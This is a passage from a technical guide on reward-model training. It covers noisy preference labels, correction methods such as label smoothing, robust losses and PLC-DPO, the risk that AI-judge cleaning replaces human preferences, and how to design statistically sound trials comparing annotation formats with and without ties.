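    = L(d) · [ (1 − e)² − e² ] / (1 − 2e)
    = L(d)
```

The last step works because (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e. In the example, robust(−1) is 1.647, and 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is the clean loss. Both formulas work for reward models, and for DPO if d is the implied reward gap.

Smoothing doesn't undo the flips in this way. With the ordinary loss, the best gap has no limit when the labels are clean, but randomly flipping 20% of them lowers it to 1.39. If the team also smooths with e = 0.2, the truly better response has an average target of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the best gap falls further to 0.75. Smoothing limits how confident the model can become, which helps when it would otherwise memorize wrong labels.

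The robust loss has the opposite problem because it has no lower bound. As the gap d grows, L(d) approaches 0 while L(−d) grows about as fast as d, so with e = 0.2 the loss falls by about a third of a point for each point the gap grows. At a gap of 10, it is about −3.3. The flipped labels are supposed to counter this, but they can only if the model treats similar pairs alike. A model that memorizes individual pairs can keep lowering its loss on each one.

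Even without memorization, the average robust loss has no lower bound if the team sets e too high. For example, if the true flip rate is 10% and the team uses 0.2, the average loss becomes 1.17 · L(d) − 0.17 · L(−d).

Yet the error rate e is hard to estimate. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If both groups made independent random errors at the same rate e, they would disagree on 2e(1 − e) of pairs. Disagreement of about 37% would then put e at about 0.25, but this calculation treats every difference of opinion as a mistake.

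Smoothing can also make results worse when it isn't needed. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compared label-smoothed DPO with ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback, without adding any errors. Across three models and seven sets of prompts, the smoothed version won less than half the time in 18 of 21 cases.

### Human errors are not random flips

Both losses assume that an annotator is as likely to misjudge an obvious pair as a close one, but GPT-4's agreement with human labels was near 50% for pairs with reward gaps around zero and over 95% for those with the largest gaps. Annotators also make more mistakes on long or technical prompts, and some of their errors are systematic, such as favoring the longer response.

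Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of obvious pairs, with 2% of votes for the weaker response, and close pairs, with 38%. The average is 20%, so a team might set e to 0.2 for everything. With many votes on similar pairs, a model would learn these gaps:

| Loss | Obvious pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| Smoothed, e = 0.2 | 1.31 | 0.29 |
| Robust, e = 0.2 | No limit | 0.85 |

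Smoothing makes the model too cautious about obvious pairs. The robust loss puts no limit on the score gap for those pairs and exaggerates the gap for close ones. If the votes on close pairs were split because the responses are nearly equal, the ordinary loss was already right, since the Bradley-Terry model predicts split votes when two scores are close. Correcting those votes as if they were errors would remove useful information about how close the responses are.

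### Methods for errors that depend on the pair

Pan and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to match two sets of items. One set contains responses with their recorded labels, and the other contains responses with the reward model's predictions. The cost of matching item i in the first set to item j in the second is

```
cost = distance between text i and text j
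     + mismatch between label i and prediction j
```

The method matches only a fixed share of the data, such as 80%. It leaves out the items that are hardest to match, so they don't affect that training step. Suppose nine of ten similar refusals are labeled safe and one is labeled unsafe. If the model predicts "safe" for all ten, the unsafe label has no good match nearby, so the method will probably exclude it.

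The method works if similar texts should have similar labels. It could wrongly exclude a correct label on a program that differs from a working one by a single bug. It would also miss a bias that annotators share. If they rated all long answers too highly, those labels would easily match each other. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when noise has a systematic pattern.

Cho and colleagues' method, PLC-DPO, makes a separate decision for each pair during training. It takes the implied reward gap, subtracts a running average and divides by a running standard deviation. The result, z, measures how strongly the model agrees with the label compared with other pairs. The method then scores three possibilities:

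```
label correct:   a + z / t1
label reversed:  b − z / t1
tie:             c − |z| / t2
```

Here a, b and c are starting preferences, while t1 and t2 control how sharply z separates the options. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With a, b and c equal and both t values at 1, a pair with z = −2 gets a weight of about 0.96 for "reversed" and 0.02 for each of the others. The loss uses these weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that pulls the gap toward zero. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and the correction has little effect on pairs where no option has a clearly higher weight than the others.

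Because z is relative to the average gap, it can be negative even when the model agrees with the label. If the average gap is 3, a pair with a gap of 1 has a negative z. Cho and colleagues rightly caution that the weights guide training and do not identify which labels are wrong.

### Results with injected errors

Pan and colleagues turned the ratings in three datasets into good or bad labels, flipped 20% of the training labels and left the test labels alone. The table shows the average squared error of the predicted scores, so lower is better:

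| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best existing method for noisy labels | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| Optimal transport | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Optimal transport did best, though usually by a small margin over the strongest alternative. The researchers flipped labels at fixed rates, regardless of how difficult each response was to judge. The experiment therefore shows that the method handles random flips, but doesn't test it on errors that depend on difficulty, which it was designed to handle.

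Cho and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in two preference datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. According to a reward model, PLC-DPO beat ordinary DPO trained on the same corrupted data 72.3% and 69.5% of the time. Without the flips, it won 50.0% and 50.9% of the time. Its advantage appeared almost entirely when labels were flipped, which is good evidence that the method can correct or neutralize random flips. ROPO, which combines filtering with a modified loss, did almost as well with 30% flips, winning 69.3% and 68.7% of the time.

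PLC-DPO was worse at identifying the flipped pairs. In a test with 20% of pairs flipped, the average "reversed" weight was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest. Because there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they received about 62% of the total "reversed" weight, though some of them may have had natural errors.

Cho and colleagues also replaced 30% of UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally rated responses. PLC-DPO's win rate over ordinary DPO rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. But the tie weight barely rose, from an average of 0.084 for other pairs to 0.094 for the inserted ties. The "reversed" weight rose more, from 0.127 to 0.194. Mixing the correct and reversed losses acts like a soft label, so the mixture probably did more than the tie option to reduce arbitrary preferences.

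### Results with natural noise

There is less evidence from unaltered data. When Cho and colleagues trained models on Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues as released, PLC-DPO won 56.5% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, and ROPO won 53.1%. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from AI judges, PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% across three models and ROPO averaged 59.6%. They repeated the UltraFeedback test with three random seeds, and each method led on some sets of prompts. PLC-DPO seems to improve on ordinary DPO with these datasets, but it has no clear lead over the best alternative.

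These win rates also don't show that either method corrected human mistakes. A loss that stops reward gaps from growing too large could improve the responses even if every label were right.

The most direct test on human disagreement used MultiPref. The method gave ties an average weight of 0.081 when annotators agreed, 0.090 when they were divided and 0.100 when most called a tie. The order is sensible and the differences are statistically significant, but they are very small, and the weight was low even when most annotators called a tie. Cho and colleagues applied an already trained model to these pairs, so the test doesn't show whether training on them with PLC-DPO would help.

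### How cleaning can replace people's preferences

All of these methods use a model to decide which human judgments count. If the model ranks responses differently from the annotators, cleaning can erase the preferences the team wanted to learn.

In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, each pair has a short response and a long one that are equally accurate. People prefer the short response in 600 pairs, but an AI judge always prefers the long one. Removing every pair where the judge disagrees with the human label leaves 400 pairs, all of which favor the long response. Flipping those labels instead makes all 1,000 pairs favor the long response. Either way, a model trained on the cleaned data would learn to prefer long responses, even though people preferred the short one more often.

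The same thing can happen on a large scale. Driss and colleagues collected labels from Gemini 3 Flash for the 155,577 Arena pairs that people had judged. Suppose the two sets of labels match on 68% of pairs. Removing the mismatches would leave about 105,800 pairs, and flipping them would change about 49,800 labels. Either way, every remaining label would be Gemini's. Human judgments would at most affect which pairs stayed, and the reward model could learn no preference that Gemini's labels didn't contain. If the team then used Gemini to evaluate the result, the cleaning would probably seem successful.

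Wang and colleagues' results may include a real case of this. They tested their reward models on the original human validation labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two agreed. Ordinary training did better on the human labels than training that flipped or smoothed suspicious labels, but the models trained with flipping or smoothing were more stable on the other two sets. They conclude that ordinary training had overfitted to noise.

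But learning from noisy data can't help a model predict random errors in validation labels, so the ordinary reward models must have learned something systematic about how people chose. Only further human judgments could show whether it was a bias, such as favoring confident wording, or a genuine preference that GPT-4 doesn't share.

### Checking flags with people

Before acting on flags, a team should have new annotators judge a random sample of flagged pairs without seeing the flag or the original label. Several people should judge each pair so that the team can tell mistakes from differences of opinion. With 200 flagged pairs, an estimate that 40% of labels are wrong has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. A similar sample of unflagged pairs will show how many errors the model missed.

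If most flagged labels are clear mistakes, relabeling the pairs makes sense, or removing them if relabeling costs too much. Flipping the labels automatically is reasonable only if nearly all are wrong and the prompts are sound. If new annotators disagree with each other, their vote share is a better label than the original or the model's. The team should also compare the removed pairs with the rest by topic, length and annotator, to see whether the filter mostly removes one group's answers or one kind of prompt. They should keep a record of the original label and the name of the model that flagged it, so that others can undo the cleaning.

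## Testing whether a format change altered what was learned

When a team changes its annotation format and retrains, the new reward model will almost always score differently from the old one. The format may not be the reason, because the prompts, annotators, budget or test labels may also have changed, and even retraining on identical data gives a slightly different model. To attribute the difference to the format, the team has to keep everything else the same and know how large a difference chance alone would produce.

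### A matched comparison

Wang and colleagues set three conditions for a fair comparison of ratings and preferences. Both must cover the same prompts and responses, annotators must give each in the format that training will use, and the labels must be good enough for a difference to show. They built HelpSteer2-Preference to meet these conditions, but its annotators always gave ratings first, which may have influenced their comparisons. Randomly assigning each annotator to one format avoids this influence.

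| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same prompts and responses in both formats | One format had easier pairs |
| Random assignment, with one format per annotator | One group was more careful, or habits from one screen carried over to the other |
| Equal paid time | One format won because it cost more |
| Some pairs repeated, half of them in swapped order | Answers look consistent only because annotators favor one side of the screen |
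| Several training runs per format | One run was lucky |
| Identical training and evaluation code | The software caused the difference |
| New annotators judge the results in every format | The advantage exists only in the model's own format, as Bansal and colleagues found |

A team can compare the two formats with equal numbers of labels or at equal cost. The first comparison shows which format's labels are more useful, and the second shows which format is better value for money. If annotators work faster with one format, the two comparisons can favor different formats, so both are worth reporting.

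Repeated training runs matter because small differences are common. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists two reward models with the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. One scored 60.0 on the benchmark and the other 59.1. The language models trained against them scored 59.5 and 60.3 on other tasks, reversing the order. Evaluation code can also cause differences. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* notes that many public reward models produce several outputs, although standard code is written for a single score.

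Collecting more votes on the same prompts can't replace adding prompts. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators each judged all 400 pairs of an AI-written answer and a real one from an online platform. They answered two questions per pair, giving 80,000 judgments. But the paper reports separate win rates for three ways of generating the AI answers, each based on 132 or 134 pairs. When used to estimate the result on new prompts, each win rate has a standard error of up to 4.4 percentage points, however many people judge each pair.

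### What to measure

**Annotator agreement** is hard to compare between formats. Two annotators who both find the responses equal will agree half the time if they have to pick a winner and do so at random, but every time if they can mark a tie. A fairer measure is how well one annotator's answer in each format predicts the majority answer of new annotators who all use the same format.

**Repeat consistency** takes more data to measure than studies usually collect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated comparisons three days later. They chose the same response in 73.9% of the 46 cases they had first rated "much better" and 58.6% of the 29 they had rated "slightly better". It is plausible that people repeat stronger preferences more often, but the 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points. With 500 repeats per format, each rate would have a standard error of about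 2 points.

**Reward-model accuracy** is the share of test pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. It does not depend on how far apart the two scores are.

**Calibration** takes the size of the gap between rewards into account. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of responses a 70% chance of winning, about 70% of them win. Tripling every reward would turn that 70% into 93% without changing accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. A change in how annotators report ties could easily affect calibration more than accuracy.

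**Learned feature weights** show whether a format made the model rely more on something like length. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicts annotators' choices from 12 differences between two responses, such as the number of headings. A team can fit the same kind of regression to each reward model's choices:

```
P(model ranks A above B) = σ( b + w1 · difference in length
                                + w2 · difference in headings + ... )
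```

Standardizing each difference first makes the weights comparable. A larger w1 means that length predicts the model's choices better, but longer responses may also contain more useful information. The padding test described earlier can show whether length itself affects the choices.

**The trained policy's behavior** is the outcome that matters most to users. It is also the most expensive to measure, so teams often rely on reward-model accuracy to predict it.

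### How well accuracy predicts the trained model

Malik and colleagues tested this prediction in two ways. In the first, one language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each of 113 reward models picked the response it scored highest. Across seven sets of tasks, the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

The second test used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

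| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Task score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family and prompts as the language model | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, trained on deliberately flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Different base model | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same model family, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |

Very poor reward models harmed the language model or helped it little. But among the nine in the first row, a 19-point range in accuracy made almost no difference, and the correlation between the two scores is slightly negative (about −0.3). The most accurate of all 17 reward models barely improved the language model. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from a variety of training settings, which may have hidden some differences between reward models. Even so, a 2-point gain in reward-model accuracy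 is weak evidence that a format change will improve the final model.

Other studies support this caution. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the results of training with it, and using different prompts for the accuracy test and the training could weaken it further. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), higher RewardBench scores didn't always lead to better Arena-Hard results. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model appeared to improve Arena-Hard results mainly by making responses longer, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

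A reward model's test accuracy predicts training results better when the test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. The reward models' accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained models' results, while their accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its test of personal preferences also predicted results better than other benchmarks did.

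The choice of measure also matters. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures and found that accuracy best predicted how people judged models after DPO training. It also found that a reward model's low-end scores may be more predictive than its average score, possibly because training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons. The accuracy of their verdicts predicted training results poorly, but a score that also checked their reasons correlated with those results at 0.947 on HelpSteer3.

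Accuracy falls short partly because it counts every wrong ranking equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that some errors barely affect reinforcement learning, such as errors about responses the language model almost never writes. Scoring a mediocre but common response too low can even help, because training might otherwise get stuck on it. Versions of accuracy that account for these effects usually predicted training results better, but the correlation could still be weak.

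Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything a language model writes, the scores provide little signal for training, even if every ranking is right. In the experiments in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the variance of the scores was strongly related to how much the trained model improved. Training on ties shrinks some of the gaps between scores, so a team comparing tie formats should check this variance before concluding that ties helped or hurt.

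### Accuracy ceilings

Even a perfect reward model will score below 100% if some test labels are wrong. If a random 20% are flipped, it scores 80%. For a model with true accuracy a and a flip rate e,

```
measured accuracy = a · (1 − e) + (1 − a) · e
                  = e + a · (1 − 2e)
```

With a label-flip rate of e = 0.2, true accuracies of 70% and 80% are measured as 62% and 68%. Flipped labels therefore lower both models' scores and shrink the difference between them, in this case from 10 points to 6.

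Repeated judgments give a rough estimate of e, using the same calculation as for the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. If errors are independent, the 68% match rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives e = 0.2 and an accuracy ceiling of 80%. The ceiling is higher than the match rate because either of the two answers can be wrong. The real ceiling may be higher than 80%, since a repeat answer of "about the same" counted as a mismatch. But a reward model can score above the ceiling by learning annotators' systematic errors, such as often choosing the longer response by mistake.

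Ties lower the ceiling too. Suppose 22% of test pairs are true ties and annotators had to pick winners at random. A perfect model gets all of the other 78% right and half of the ties, for a total of 89%. (The 22% matches the share of zeros in HelpSteer2-Preference, though those were split votes.)

Dropping ties from the test set raises accuracy without improving the model. A model that is right on 75% of clear pairs scores 69.5% when ties are included. A team that adds a tie option and drops the ties from its new test set could mistake the 5.5-point rise for progress.

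Selecting only clear preferences has a similar effect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 821 usable judgments, including 148 ties, but tested its reward model only on the 291 marked "much better". Its 72.8% accuracy is therefore not comparable with a score on all pairs. To avoid these problems, a team should test every model on the same pairs and report results for tied pairs separately.

### How many test pairs a trial needs

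HelpSteer2-Preference's validation set has 352 pairs. At 75% accuracy, a set of that size has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 352), or 2.3 points, and a 95% interval from about 70.5% to 79.5%, so it could not reliably detect a 2-point improvement. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes PPE, a benchmark with 16,038 human preference pairs. At 70% accuracy, its standard error would be about 0.4 points.

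Suppose a team wants to tell 70% accuracy from 72%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. These requirements correspond to the values 1.96 and 0.84 below. If it tests each model on a separate set of pairs, the number needed per model is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.70 · 0.30 + 0.72 · 0.28) / 0.02²
  ≈ 8,070
```

Testing both models on the same pairs usually requires far fewer. Some pairs are easy enough for both models to get right, and others have labels that both get wrong. These pairs don't affect the difference in accuracy, so the comparison depends only on pairs where exactly one model is right. If s is the share of such pairs and d is the difference in accuracy,

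```
n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s − d²) / d²
```

| Share of pairs where exactly one model is right | Shared test pairs needed for d = 2 points |
|---|---|
| 41%, as expected if their errors are unrelated | 8,070 |
| 20% | 3,910 |
| 10% | 1,950 |

For example, suppose both models are tested on the same 4,000 pairs, and 440 pairs are judged correctly only by the new model and 360 only by the old one. The new model is ahead by 80 pairs, or 2 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about √800, or 28 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 4,000 pairs, the standard error would have been about 1 percentage point, and the same difference would have been only borderline significant.

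If 20% of the test labels are flipped, a true difference of 2 points appears as 1.2 points, and the paired test needs about 2.8 times as many pairs. Collecting several votes per test pair reduces the problem.

More test pairs can't correct for differences between training runs. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs of the same setup, detecting a 2-point difference requires about four runs per format, and five would be safer.

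### How benchmarks treat ties

Most reward-model benchmarks include only pairs with a known winner. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five of them, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. If an AI judge gives several responses the same top rating, Malik and colleagues give it partial credit, such as half a point if the correct response ties with one other. This matches the average result of breaking the tie at random, so a judge that rates everything the same still scores 25%. About 2% of the item-level results in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling* are fractional scores.

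The sixth subset, called Ties, has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests:

- Does every correct answer score higher than every incorrect one?
- Is the margin between correct and incorrect answers larger than the spread among the correct ones?

The table shows three made-up models. The margin is the lowest correct score minus the highest incorrect one.

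| Model | Red | Green | Blue | Brown (incorrect) | All correct answers higher? | Margin larger than spread? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes, 2.2 against 0.8 |
| B | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.0 | Yes | No, 2.2 against 2.8 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | No | No |

Model B never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, but it favors "red" so strongly that reinforcement learning could teach a language model to answer "red" almost every time. Ordinary accuracy wouldn't reveal this. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by the same number doesn't change either result, so the score can be used to compare reward models with different scales.

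The subset is a useful but narrow check on a reward model trained with ties. Its questions have definite right answers, so it doesn't test whether the model recognizes the ties that annotators declare between, for example, two good essays. With 102 prompts, a score of around 80% has a standard error of roughly 4 points. The Ties score also correlated relatively weakly with the quality of the reward models' picks in the 16-response test, though Malik and colleagues note that the tasks in that test don't directly measure the skill that Ties tests.

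Later studies often leave out the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) removed it, leaving 1,763 prompts, because it didn't fit the evaluation method, and *Calibrated Preference Learning* also excluded it. A team comparing published averages should check whether each one includes Ties. A model that scores 70 on each of the other five subsets and 90 on Ties averages 73.3 with Ties and 70 without it.

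### A trial of forced choice against a tie option

This plan tests whether a tie option improves a reward model when both formats have the same annotation budget.

1. **Pairs.** Collect 15,000 prompts typical of the product, with two responses each. Use 10,000 pairs for training and 5,000 for testing, and keep some spare training pairs. Show responses in random order.
2. **Annotators.** Recruit 240 people. Randomly assign 120 to the training pairs and 120 to the test pairs, then randomly split each group between the formats.
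3. **Screens.** Both screens offer "A is better", "B is better", "can't tell", "not qualified" and "skip". Only one adds "equally good" and "equally bad". Leave out any follow-up question after a tie, because it would make ties slower to give. As in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, hide model names, training methods and automatic scores.
4. **Time.** Pay both training groups for the same number of hours. If one finishes early, give it spare pairs. Report results for equal hours and for the shared 10,000 pairs.
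5. **Repeats.** At least three days later, have each training group repeat 500 pairs in swapped order and another 500 in the original order.
6. **Reward models.** Train five per format with different random seeds, starting from the same model family as the language model they will later train. Give ties a soft label of 0.5. Train five more on the tie-option data with the ties removed, to separate the effect of offering the option from the effect of training on ties. Finally, repeat the training with a different fifth of the annotators left out each time, to check that no small group drives the result.
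7. **Test labels.** Collect three votes per test pair in each format. Call a pair clear if the majorities in both formats choose the same winner, and tied if most annotators with the tie option mark a tie.
8. **Main result.** Compare accuracy on the clear pairs, using the same pairs for every model. If 4,000 are clear and exactly one model is right on 20% of them, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference.
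9. **Other results.** Measure calibration, the weight on length, and accuracy against the votes in each format. Also compare the average size of the reward gap on tied pairs with its size on clear pairs.
10. **Trained policies.** Train a language model with each reward model from the two main groups. For 1,000 new prompts, compare a randomly chosen policy from each format, with new annotators judging every comparison in both formats. About 780 comparisons with a winner are enough to detect a true win rate of 55%.

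The plan requires about 54,000 judgments. At three minutes each, that is 2,700 hours, or $37,800 at the $14 hourly rate used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. More than half of this cost is for test labels. A team that only needs to detect a 3-point difference could use fewer than half as many test pairs.

A small pilot should come first, to check the time per judgment, the share of ties and how often the models disagree. The team should also decide how it will interpret the results before collecting the main data:

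| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The tie-option model is more accurate on clear pairs | The tie option improved what the model learned about which response is better |
| Accuracy is similar, but the tie-option model has smaller gaps on tied pairs | The tie option reduced arbitrary preferences |
| The tie-option model does better only after dropping ties from its own test set | The test became easier |
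| The forced-choice model is more accurate | Annotators probably marked ties on pairs where they could have seen a difference |
| Removing ties from training makes the tie-option model better | The 0.5 labels did harm, so try another way of training on ties |
| The reward models differ, but the trained policies don't | The format change had no detectable benefit for users |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the formats are equivalent. If the difference on clear pairs is 0.5 points with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 1.9, the team can rule out a 2-point improvement, but a 1-point improvement remains possible.
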